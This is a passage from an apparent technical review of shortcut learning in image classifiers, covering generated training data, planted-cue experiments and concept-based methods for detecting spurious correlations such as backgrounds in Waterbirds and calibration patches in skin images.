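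### Whether classifiers inherit the correlations

Generators pick up characteristics of their training data. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) trained diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise, on different image collections. A classifier then identified which collection each picture's model had been trained on with 77.6% accuracy, close to the reference accuracy of 82.0%. This result does not show whether the models had also learned associations between objects and backgrounds.

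Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *Diffusing DeBias*. In 95% of the Waterbirds training pictures, the background matches the kind of bird. They trained a diffusion model on these pictures, generated 1,000 pictures of each class, and trained a classifier on the generated pictures alone. They then ran the classifier on the real training pictures. If it had learned to use the background, it should misclassify mainly the birds on mismatched backgrounds.

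Its errors identified which birds were on a matching background with 89% accuracy. On a set of faces where age and gender were linked in 99.5% of pictures, the accuracy was 96%. If these are ordinary accuracies, they are worse than the result of calling every picture "matching", which would score 95% on the birds and 99.5% on the faces.

A second result is more convincing. Ciranni and colleagues used the errors to divide the real pictures into groups and trained a new classifier with Group DRO, which gives the most weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background) was 62.6% with ordinary training, 90.3% with the groups inferred from the errors, and 91.4% with the true groups. The inferred groups would hardly have worked so well if the errors had been unrelated to the background, so the classifier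 that made them had probably learned the shortcut from the generated pictures.

Ciranni and colleagues also say that the diffusion model amplifies the correlation. Checks by two annotators and a captioning model confirmed that the expected backgrounds appeared in the generated images. But the study doesn't report what share of the backgrounds matched, so that share can't be compared with the original 95%. The study is therefore better evidence that the model inherits the correlation than that it amplifies it.

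Generated pictures can also weaken a shortcut if people choose what to generate. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) generated equal numbers of pictures for every combination of label and spurious attribute. They trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures, then retrained only its last layer on the real ones. Stable Diffusion 1.4 often drew water when they asked for a waterbird on land, so they also tried DreamBooth, which adapts the generator to a small set of example pictures, here 100 per group.

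The table gives some of their worst-group accuracies in per cent. In CelebA, the label is blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender. In UTKFace, the label is gender and the spurious attribute is age. "Severe" means 99.9% of the real training pictures follow the correlation.

| Training method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, severe | CelebA | CelebA, severe | UTKFace | UTKFace, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
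| Ordinary, real pictures only | 63.7 | 29.0 | 47.8 | 31.7 | 74.3 | 31.0 |
| Group DRO, real pictures only | 91.4 | 23.5 | 88.9 | 27.2 | 81.6 | 30.5 |
| Stable Diffusion, then real pictures | 74.6 | 69.9 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
| DreamBooth, then real pictures | 89.3 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 57.9 | 66.9 |

Generated pictures helped most when the real data had almost no counter-examples, where Group DRO failed. On the original UTKFace, however, they reduced performance on the worst group. Basu and colleagues found that DreamBooth's pictures of girls covered a narrow range of ages and demographic groups. Having equal numbers of pictures in each group was not enough when the pictures within a group were too alike. The method also requires knowing the spurious attribute beforehand.

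The outcome is less clear when developers keep adding generated pictures to their training data. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) simulated this by repeatedly training a generator, adding its pictures to the data, and training the next generator on the mixture. Ten rounds did not noticeably amplify the classifiers' bias on handwritten digits with colours unevenly distributed across the classes. On small photographs of everyday objects, networks pretrained on ImageNet became less accurate, and several showed larger disparities between subgroups.

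Zhang and colleagues also used Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes whose objects are strongly linked to their backgrounds. They hid the object and checked whether classifiers could still name it from the context. Over the rounds, the classifiers seemed to rely less on context, but their accuracy on ordinary pictures also tended to fall. A classifier that gets worse at recognising everything will also get worse at guessing from context, so the lower reliance on context is weak evidence of an improvement. The generated pictures also deteriorated. Their FID, a standard measure of distance from real pictures, rose from 57.6 in the first round to 186.4 in the third, then fell to 118.8 in the fourth.

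Other studies measured reliance on backgrounds by pasting objects onto backgrounds from the same class or a different class and comparing accuracy between the two. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) found that models trained on generated pictures did about as well on this test as a strong model trained on real ones. *Low-Biased General Annotated Dataset Generation* (2024) used training pictures generated to reduce bias. The accuracy gap was 6.4% for a ResNet-50 and 6.1% for a small vision transformer, smaller than after training on real pictures or other generated ones. Generated training data therefore does not always increase reliance on the background.

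Mixing real and generated pictures can create a shortcut that neither set has alone. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) describes models trained on photographs plus pictures that a generator had partly redrawn to balance the data. These models predicted "woman" much more often on a redrawn test set than on the original one, although both had the same gender ratio. Models trained only on generated pictures showed little difference between the two test sets. The models trained on the mix had apparently learned to associate women with the traces a generator leaves, which generated-image detectors look for.

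### Comparing concepts in real and generated pictures

One can also look for a generator's habits without training a classifier on its output. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, took 10,000 captioned web images and had four generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, make new pictures from the captions. They passed the real and generated pictures through DINOv2, a network that learned its features without labels, and used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the features as 32,000 concepts. If $\xi_k$ is the activation of concept $k$, $x$ a real picture and $x'$ a generated one, they compute

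$$\delta_k = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x')] - \mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x)]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A value of 0.5 means the concept is equally active on average in both sets. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its value is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. The exaggerated concepts include palm trees and wooden backgrounds, and the suppressed ones include DVDs, white space on documents and bird feeders. Rare concepts tended to deviate more than common ones. Some deviations were specific to a generator. The values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those for version 2.1 but at only 0.41 with those for PixArt, which has a different design.

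The measure depends on the scale of the activations, so a concept with small activations can vanish from the generated pictures without counting as suppressed. For $\delta$ to fall below the threshold of 0.1, the mean activation must drop by about 2.2. The feeder neuron in the earlier invented example had a mean of only 0.3, so $\delta$ would be 0.43 even if feeders disappeared altogether.

The comparison also measures how active a concept is overall, not how closely it is tied to a label. A generator could draw fewer feeders and still put nearly all of them beside hummingbirds. Finding a spurious correlation would require comparing how often feeders appear in generated pictures with and without hummingbirds. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that generators exaggerate every familiar pairing. If a generator rarely draws feeders, a classifier trained on its hummingbird pictures has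 less opportunity to learn to use feeders as a shortcut.

### Defining a concept with generated pictures

People can also use generated pictures to specify a shortcut they want to remove. *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Concept DRO, which replaces labels for the spurious attribute with a small set of example pictures. For Waterbirds, the researchers used Stable Diffusion to make 50 pictures of land (25 of bamboo and 25 of broadleaf trees) and 50 of water (25 of oceans and 25 of lakes). None of the prompts mentioned birds.

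They first train an ordinary classifier, which learns the shortcut, and use it to compute a feature vector $f(x)$ for every picture. A linear classifier then learns to separate the land pictures from the water pictures, which gives a direction $v$ pointing from water towards land. Each real training picture gets the score

$$s(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot v}{\|f(x)\|\,\|v\|}.$$

A statistical model divides the scores into two clusters, which serve as inferred labels for the background. Group DRO then trains a new classifier with these labels.

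Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 88.8%, close to the 89.9% that Group DRO reached with the true labels. On CelebA, it rose from 47.7% to 88.0%. These gains came with imperfect inferred labels, which had an average precision of 76.3% and an average recall of 83.9% on Waterbirds.

The choice of pictures mattered more than their number. Forty pictures gave results close to those of methods that use hand-labelled validation data. But when Yang and colleagues used prompts that simply asked for a land or water background, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 53.1%, lower than with ordinary training. This result contradicts their claim that the method is robust to the quality of the concept pictures. The successful prompts relied on knowing that the land backgrounds in Waterbirds show bamboo and broadleaf forest.

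Concept DRO needs neither outlines nor labels for individual pictures, but someone still has to suspect the shortcut, and the generator has to be able to produce it. The generator may not be able to produce the hummingbird's feeder, since bird feeders are among the concepts that Bohacek and colleagues found suppressed. Photographs of feeders could be used instead, because the method accepts example pictures from any source.

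## Experiments in which the shortcut is known in advance

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts that an ordinary ImageNet classifier uses, so researchers can't count how many a detection method misses, and a person has to judge whether each flag is right. That check is still missing for Dammu and Shah's surrogate method. Some researchers avoid the problem by working with a known shortcut. They plant a cue, such as a printed tag, in the training images of one class, or they use a dataset with a documented cue. They confirm that the trained classifier relies on the cue, then test whether a detection method finds it without being told what to look for.

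The confirmation is necessary because a classifier may ignore a planted cue. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to tell breast MRI slices with a tumour from slices without one. In each training set, all the tumour slices had one property and all the others had a different one. For example, the tumour slices came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and the rest from 3-tesla scanners. The validation slices followed the same pattern but the test slices did not, so a large drop in accuracy from validation to test indicates reliance on the property. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50.

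| Property that separated the classes | Accuracy with the cue (validation) | Accuracy without the cue (test) |
|---|---|---|
| None (largest random sample) | 76% | 82% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopause status | 85% | 71% |
| Scanner field strength | 99% | 52% |
| Slice upside down or not | 100% | 52% |

The network relied almost entirely on field strength and on orientation, and Won and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated these two experiments ten times with different patients. In the surgery-type experiment, accuracy did not drop at all. A detection method that did not report surgery type would therefore have been correct, even though the correlation in the training data was perfect.

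Field strength is also a shortcut that people cannot see. Won and colleagues show slices from both kinds of scanner and note that one cannot tell them apart by eye. A heatmap or a set of typical pictures would do little to help an auditor find such a cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises existing methods for assuming that cues are visible. Its own method ranks image regions by their importance to three models and then correlates the rankings: the model under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute. The method doesn't require anyone to see the cue, but it does require a suspected attribute and labels for it.

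### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether common explanation methods reveal a shortcut that the user does not suspect. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. They gave the training pictures of one class a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

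To confirm reliance, they defined a spurious score. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network predicts for a picture $x$ without the cue, let $x^+$ be the same picture with the cue added, and let $j$ be the class that the cue accompanied in training. The score is

$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big(f(x^+) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

If the tag accompanied X-rays of children before puberty, a score of 0.9 means that adding the tag to X-rays the network had assigned to other classes changes nine in ten of those predictions to "pre-puberty". Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

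The experiments tested three families of explanation. Feature attributions are heatmaps that give each pixel a value for its effect on the output. The four methods tested all use gradients, but Grad-CAM was not included. Concept activation, tested with a method called TCAV, measures how the class score changes along a direction in the network's activations that represents a concept. The user must supply example pictures of the concept. Training-point ranking lists the training pictures that most affect the network's loss on a given test picture.

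For heatmaps, they measured success with SSIM, an index of visual similarity between two images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. Three of the comparisons matter most here:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious network's heatmap for a tagged picture with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
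- The cause-for-concern measure compares the heatmaps of the spurious and the normal network on pictures without the tag. A high value means that someone who has only untagged pictures sees nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the normal network's heatmap for a tagged picture with the ideal heatmap. A high value means that the heatmap marks the tag although the network ignores it.

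The table gives the results for the tag with two of the four heatmap methods.

| Task | Heatmap | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Bone age | Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | Plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Knee arthritis | Guided Backprop | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
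| Dog breeds | Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag whether or not the network used it, so an auditor could not tell from them which was the case. On dogs, the plain gradient of the normal network matched the ideal heatmap slightly better (0.76) than that of the spurious network did (0.71). Part of the match may come from blank areas, since the ideal heatmap marks only a small tag and is empty nearly everywhere else.

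The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of untagged pictures do not reveal an unknown tag, but a value of 0.37 is weak similarity by their own rule, so the heatmaps of the two networks evidently differed. Two normal networks might differ just as much, and only a comparison between two such networks would show whether 0.37 is a warning sign.

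When the shortcut was a blurred background, the heatmaps failed on every measure, even though the researchers knew what to look for. A heatmap marks only where in the image the evidence lies, so even a perfect one would mark the background without showing that the blur mattered rather than the scene itself.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied pictures of them as concepts, but not the blur. When they supplied only clinical concepts, six in all, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the concept scores of the spurious and the normal network. A user could not have told from these scores that a tag was missing from the list. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

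Training-point ranking worked when the test picture contained the cue, because the top-ranked training pictures then contained it too. The method again requires knowing which test picture to choose. The ranking could also be falsely reassuring, since the top-ranked pictures for a network that had learned the cue mostly came from the correct class, which is usually a good sign.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants learned beforehand which cues might be present. Only those who had this warning and also saw TCAV results rejected the spurious network, giving it a median rating of 2.

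Explanations may have raised some doubt even among participants who were not warned. Those who saw heatmaps or TCAV gave the normal network a median rating of 4 and the spurious one a median of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both a median of 4. However, a rating of 3 does not mean that participants rejected the network, and they probably could not have said what was wrong with it.

All of these networks were trained in the ordinary way. Adebayo and colleagues mention evidence that gradients are more informative in adversarially trained networks. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the audits by Singla and Feizi and by Neuhaus and colleagues, who looked for concepts in adversarially trained networks.

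### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores*, a reply from the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the SSIM-based measures are hard to interpret. They demonstrate this on a task with a planted stripe, where the known-signal measure was 1.000 for invented ideal heatmaps and 0.965 for heatmaps of pure noise. The measures also use different units for heatmaps, concepts and training pictures, so they cannot be used to rank the three families.

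Their alternative replaces the human auditor with a second classifier. It receives an explanation and has to say whether the network behind it relies on the cue. If the explanations from spurious and clean networks have distributions $X_{\text{spurious}}$ and $X_{\text{clean}}$, an ideal classifier's loss in bits would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(X_{\text{spurious}}, X_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Real classifiers fell short of the ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. At 50%, the classifier found no information about the cue. The noise heatmaps scored 51.2% and the ideal ones 82.3%. Even the ideal ones could not reach 100%, because for unstriped pictures of the other class the two networks had identical heatmaps by design.

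The planted cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each cue, 100 spurious and 100 clean networks were trained to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and was tested on the remaining 30 of each. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on two collections, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (rendered scenes).

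| Cue | dSprites: heatmaps | dSprites: training pictures | dSprites: concepts | 3dshapes: heatmaps | 3dshapes: training pictures | 3dshapes: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9 | 88.7 | 71.5 | 100 | 67.5 | 59.5 |
| Stripe | 83.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 | 99.6 | 86.7 | 72.0 |
| Noise | 71.7 | 79.5 | 74.4 | 98.7 | 70.3 | 56.9 |

All the explanations contained some information about the cue. On 3dshapes, the heatmaps revealed which networks were spurious at least 98% of the time, even for pictures that had no cue and belonged to a class that never had one. A person looking at these heatmaps would not notice anything unusual.

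The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person who has one network can notice a cue that nobody has mentioned. The classifier in the reply was trained on 140 networks, labelled by whether they relied on the exact cue in question. An auditor has far less to work with, and Cardozo and colleagues conclude that future work should look for ways to extract the hidden information. The classifier may also have scored highly because training on altered pictures changed the networks' heatmaps in ways unrelated to reliance, such as their overall contrast. It would use any such difference.

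*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes classifiers trained with a planted shortcut at eleven rates, from 0% to 100%, on CelebA (celebrity portraits) and COCO-Stuff (COCO with labels for backgrounds as well as objects). As the rate rose, the classifiers relied less on real concepts, and the method assigned those concepts less importance. Reliance and assigned importance had a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. Nobody has to name the shortcut to see this fall in importance, but seeing it requires a series of classifiers to compare, which someone auditing a single classifier does not have.

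### One gradient step on the classifier's errors

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that searches a trained classifier for shortcuts and can then suppress them. It needs no retraining, and no labels beyond the class labels of a held-out set of pictures, the audit set. Like Barlow and the surrogate method, it starts from the classifier's errors. The idea is that a shortcut tends to be absent from the pictures the classifier misses and present in its false alarms.

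The first step is to find the concepts. For each class, Vitry and colleagues take the audit pictures that the classifier assigned to it, cut them into patches, and record the activations of the last layer before the class scores. These activations are never negative. With one patch per row, they form a matrix $A$, which non-negative matrix factorisation approximates as a product of two smaller matrices:

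$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, a pattern of activations that tend to occur together, and $U$ gives the amount of each concept in a patch. No entry is negative, so concepts can only add to one another, which tends to make them easier to recognise.

The second step uses the misclassified pictures. If a picture has activations $a$ and true class $y$, and $h$ is the part of the network that turns activations into class scores, the method changes the activations in the direction that reduces the loss:

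$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a \mathcal{L}(h(a), y).$$

The weights of the network stay the same. After setting negative values to zero, the method works out how much of each concept $a$ and $a'$ contain. Let $I_k(a)$ be 1 if concept $k$ is present in $a$ at all and 0 if it is absent. The false negatives (FN) of a class are its pictures that the classifier missed, and the false positives (FP) are pictures of other classes that the classifier assigned to it. The bias score of concept $k$ is

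$$S_k = \frac12\left[\frac{1}{|\mathrm{FN}|}\sum_{x \in \mathrm{FN}} \big(I_k(a') - I_k(a)\big) + \frac{1}{|\mathrm{FP}|}\sum_{x \in \mathrm{FP}} \big(I_k(a) - I_k(a')\big)\right].$$

The first sum counts how often the correction adds the concept to missed pictures, and the second counts how often it removes the concept from false alarms. A concept scores 1 if the correction adds it to every missed picture and removes it from every false alarm.

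This invented example has two classes, "hummingbird" and "bee", and two concepts, beak and feeder. As in the earlier example, both concepts have a weight of 1.0 for "hummingbird", while for "bee" the weights are 0.3 for beak and 0.1 for feeder. The bee score also has a constant of 0.5, and the step size $d$ is 2.

| Picture | Prediction | Beak, before and after | Feeder, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
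| Hummingbird behind leaves, no feeder | Bee | 0.4 → 1.2 | 0 → 1.0 |
| Bee on a feeder | Hummingbird | 0 → 0 | 1.0 → 0 |

In the first picture, the hummingbird score is 0.4 and the bee score is 0.62. The correction strengthens the beak, which was already present, and adds a feeder. In the second picture, the correction removes the feeder. The feeder therefore scores $\frac12(1+1) = 1$ and the beak scores 0. If the leaves had hidden the beak completely, the correction would also have added the beak, which would then have scored $\frac12(1+0) = 0.5$. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55, so they still would not have flagged the beak.

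The gradient itself does less work than the description suggests. With two classes and a last layer that takes a weighted sum, the formula for the step becomes

$$a' = a + d\,(1-p_y)\,(w^y - w^{\text{other}}),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class and $w^y$ and $w^{\text{other}}$ are the weights of the two classes. Every picture with the same true label moves in the same direction. Vitry and colleagues use $d = 20{,}000$, having found that large steps made the score more reliable, and a step of that size should swamp the original activations. The corrected activations are then almost the same for all missed pictures of a class. The score mainly records whether the last layer counts a concept in favour of the class, and whether the concept was absent from the misses and present in the false alarms. This is an inference from the formulas and not an experimental result.

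Part of the object itself can also be flagged as a shortcut, though this does not make the score wrong. Suppose that some land birds have a bill like a duck's. If the classifier calls them waterbirds because of the bill, and misses waterbirds whose bill is out of view, the bill will get a high score.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Vitry and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds and on CelebA, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. The background matches the kind of bird in most training pictures but in only half of the test pictures. For CelebA, Vitry and colleagues chose training portraits in which hair colour and gender were linked in 95% of cases. The test portraits include only 180 blond men but 9,767 non-blond women. A classifier could misjudge every blond man with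 little loss of overall accuracy, so studies report worst-group accuracy.

On Waterbirds, the factorisation reliably produced at least one concept whose most typical patches showed almost only background. In concepts with a bias score above 0.55, background made up over 80% of the pixels on average. A separate model that names what patches show gave labels such as "bamboo" for the land concept and "wave" for the water concept. The researchers used outlines of the birds to check the results, but the method does not need them.

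To test whether the classifier relied on the flagged concepts, they removed those concepts from each test picture's activations, rescaled the remainder to the activations' original size, and classified the result with the last layer. As a control, they removed the same number of concepts at random. The table gives percentages averaged over ten training runs, with ± showing the spread.

| Benchmark | Concepts removed | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
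|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | 82.1 ± 0.3 | 45.9 ± 1.5 |
| Waterbirds | Flagged | 86.4 ± 1.7 | 63.8 ± 4.0 |
| Waterbirds | Random | 84.8 ± 1.4 | 43.7 ± 8.5 |
| CelebA | None | 95.3 ± 0.1 | 43.4 ± 2.5 |
| CelebA | Flagged | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 53.8 ± 4.1 |
| CelebA | Random | 94.1 ± 1.2 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |

Removing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 points on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the classifier relied on those concepts, because removing random ones did not help the worst group. On CelebA, the results of random removals varied so widely that some probably did better than the targeted removal. If blond men are the worst group in CelebA, the gain there also amounts to only about 19 people.

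The repaired classifiers still perform far worse than retrained ones. Group DRO, which uses labels for the spurious attribute, reaches about 90% on both benchmarks. The repaired classifier's 63.8% on Waterbirds is close to the 62.6% that Yang and colleagues and Ciranni and colleagues report for ordinary training, so its score before the repair was unusually low. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but it suggests treating the gain as a test of the flags, not as evidence that the repair is competitive.

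It is doubtful whether the method found the planted cue on CelebA. The researchers compared the presence of each flagged concept with the true gender label, using a correlation that is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match. The flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts, and no concept exceeded 0.4. On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for the others.

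Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over the whole face, so no concept built from small patches can capture it. The flagged concepts showed hair, lips, eye make-up and dark backgrounds, each of which correlates with gender to some extent. One concept for "blond" showed long blond hair. It is spurious if it represents length, but not if it represents colour, which is what the label means. The researchers think it may represent length, but the patches show both.

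Their results on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with planted colours, were also mixed. Worst-group accuracy was 31.2% before the flagged concepts were removed and between 15.0% and 30.4% afterwards, depending on the audit set. Removing random concepts lowered it more in each case. Colour and shape seem to share concepts in these networks, so removing one damages the other. The method never flagged a colour concept for the digit nine, whose planted colour was grey.

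For networks trained without a colour shortcut, the method still flagged one or two concepts on average at the threshold of 0.55. None scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have prevented these false alarms, but it would also have missed more real shortcuts.

Like the other methods that start from errors, this one works less well when a shortcut causes few errors. On the digits, its scores were less reliable when the audit set had the same correlation as the training set. If a classifier makes few mistakes, Vitry and colleagues recommend collecting difficult pictures for it.

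### Encoding a planted cue and relying on it

Removing a concept and measuring how the predictions change directly tests whether a model relies on it, unlike finding the concept in the activations. *Representation Is Not Reliance* shows this difference by comparing a model trained with a shortcut to one trained without it. Automatic concept discovery in the first model found visual patterns that carry the shortcut, and examples of these patterns then defined the same concepts in the second model. The concepts were still separable in the second model and tied to particular places in the image, although its training had given it no reason to use them. An audit based only on finding concepts in the activations would therefore have reported the same concepts for both models.

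Interventions supplied the missing evidence, because weakening the shortcut concepts in the regions that carried them changed how much the predictions depended on them. The study also traced the concepts from layer to layer and found that they faded only at the end of the network, where it averages over positions. Methods that use only the final feature vector, as several in this literature do, may therefore be worse at detecting shortcuts than methods that use slightly earlier layers.

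*Inference Dynamics* (2026) adds that, conversely, a concept may affect the prediction before a linear probe can easily find it. A cue's effect on the activations can also spread beyond the cue's original location while that location still controls the prediction. *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) points out a related weakness in methods that test separately whether a layer encodes each concept. If two concepts tend to occur together, such methods flag both, even if only one is relevant to the outcome.

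### Coloured patches in pictures of skin

Concepts from a matrix factorisation still need someone to look at patches and name them. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, have a vision-language model write the concepts in words. The model produces 16 descriptions of each unlabelled training picture. A second model, CLIP, which measures how well a text fits a picture, scores each description by how much better it fits its own picture than the others in the batch:

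$$R(c, x) = \log \frac{\exp(t_c^{\top} v_x/\tau)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(t_c^{\top} v_{x'}/\tau)}.$$

Here $t_c$ and $v_x$ are CLIP's vectors for the description and the picture, the sum runs over all pictures in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the score separates good fits from poor ones. "A bird outdoors" scores low because it fits many pictures, while "olive-green body with dark wing bars" scores higher. Further training makes the model more likely to write descriptions like the high-scoring ones. The training pictures, about 1,300 photographs of plants and animals, had no class names.

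Xiang and colleagues applied the trained model to ISIC, a collection of skin photographs with a documented shortcut. Coloured calibration patches appear next to many of the harmless lesions but not the malignant ones. The model was given no mention of patches, yet it generated concepts such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". A person reading these concepts could have suspected a shortcut.

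The next step did use knowledge of the shortcut. The researchers ranked groups of similar concepts by how well each group identified pictures from the part of the collection with patches, and kept the top ten. These concepts flagged 6,463 training pictures. Of these, 95.5% had a patch (precision), and they included 83.4% of all pictures with patches (recall). The vocabulary can therefore describe the patches, but these results do not show that the method would have picked out the relevant concepts without knowledge of the shortcut.

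To measure reliance on the patch, Xiang and colleagues inserted it into malignant test images that the classifier had judged correctly. The classifier then called 74.9% of them benign. After they removed the flagged images and retrained the classifier, the share fell to 59.9%. This classifier is a weighted sum of concept scores, so the result may not hold for an ordinary network.

After the repair, an inserted patch still misled the classifier more than half the time. If the precision and recall apply to the removed pictures, roughly 1,200 pictures of harmless lesions with patches stayed in the training set, which may have been enough to preserve the association. An inserted patch may also cause errors because it makes a picture unusual. It would help to separate the two explanations to insert patches into pictures of harmless lesions that have none and count how often the classifier's answer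 changes to "malignant".

*Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method for natural and medical pictures, began with a fixed list of concepts, such as "bed". The researchers used a text-to-image generator to make example pictures of each concept and divided the training pictures into clusters. If a concept favoured "cat" strongly in some clusters and weakly in others, they treated it as spurious and mixed pictures of it into the other classes. They acknowledge that this cannot work if every cat in the data lies on a bed, because nothing then distinguishes the bed from the cat.

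### From planted cues to unknown ones

A method that finds a planted cue may not find an unknown shortcut, partly because researchers tend to use their knowledge of the cue when setting up the experiment. Vitry and colleagues chose their threshold and patch size by comparing the results with the true backgrounds in Waterbirds and the true colours of the digits. In a test closer to a real audit, they reused the Waterbirds settings on CelebA, and the flagged concepts matched the planted attribute only weakly. Xiang and colleagues needed labels for the patches to choose their concepts, and TCAV found the tag only after someone had supplied pictures of tags.

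Planted cues are also unusually strong and clearly defined. The background matches the bird in nearly all of the Waterbirds training pictures, and Adebayo and colleagues kept only networks in which the cue changed more than 85% of the other predictions. By contrast, fewer than a third of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures show any part of a feeder, and the classifiers may be responding to something closer to a red, flower-like shape. A method that isolates open water as a separate concept might split such a shortcut among several concepts or merge it with the bird.

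The proportion of networks that have the shortcut also affects how often a method's flags are correct. In the experiments of Cardozo and colleagues, half the networks relied on the cue. Suppose instead that only 10 in every 100 have the shortcut, and that a method judges 80% of networks correctly, whether or not they have it. It will flag 8 of those 10 and also 18 of the other 90, so most of its flags will be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to an audit that searches for a few shortcuts among thousands of harmless concepts.

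A method may also be unable to express an unknown cue. Kumar (2026) warns in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* that a fixed vocabulary can miss important parts of what a network computes. Methods that discover their own concepts can also miss cues. Adebayo and colleagues note that a method that first divides images into segments could find a tag but not a blur.

Failures are more informative in this respect, because a method that misses a cue controlling nearly every prediction is unlikely to find a weaker cue of the same kind. The failures on blur therefore matter for generated-image detectors. In experiments on these detectors, researchers have planted compression differences that, like blur, affect the whole image and are hard to see.

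## Searches for unknown shortcuts in pretrained models and datasets

Someone auditing an ordinary classifier has no planted cue to look for. Several recent methods get candidate shortcuts from an auxiliary model, such as CLIP or a captioning model, that has learned many visual concepts from broad data. People then don't have to inspect neurons or guess at features, but each method can find only shortcuts that its auxiliary model represents.

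### Concepts that accompany a class in the data

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) searches a dataset for skewed associations without examining any classifier trained on it. Choi and Lim trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 units on CLIP's activations for ImageNet's training pictures. CLIP divides each picture into 256 patches, so every unit gives a rough 16 × 16 map of where its concept appears. They dropped units that never responded strongly and units that responded to too many pictures, which left 3,103. GPT-4o named these from the pictures that activated them most, for about $7 in total. The names help people read the results but are not used in the scoring.

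The scoring measures how much CLIP needs a concept to recognise the class. Let $s(x)$ be the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture $x$ and the class name, and let $m_c$ be the mask of concept $c$. Averaging over pictures of class $y$ gives

$$N = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{s(x)}{s(x \odot (1-m_c))}\right], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{s(x \odot m_c)}{s(x)}\right], \qquad A = \frac{N+S}{2}.$$

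The necessity $N$ is high if hiding the concept lowers the similarity, and the sufficiency $S$ is high if the concept alone preserves it. Concepts whose alignment score $A$ is high relative to the class's other scores are target concepts, which define the class, and the rest are context concepts. A context concept counts as a bias if its mean activation over the class is at least one standard deviation above the average for context concepts.

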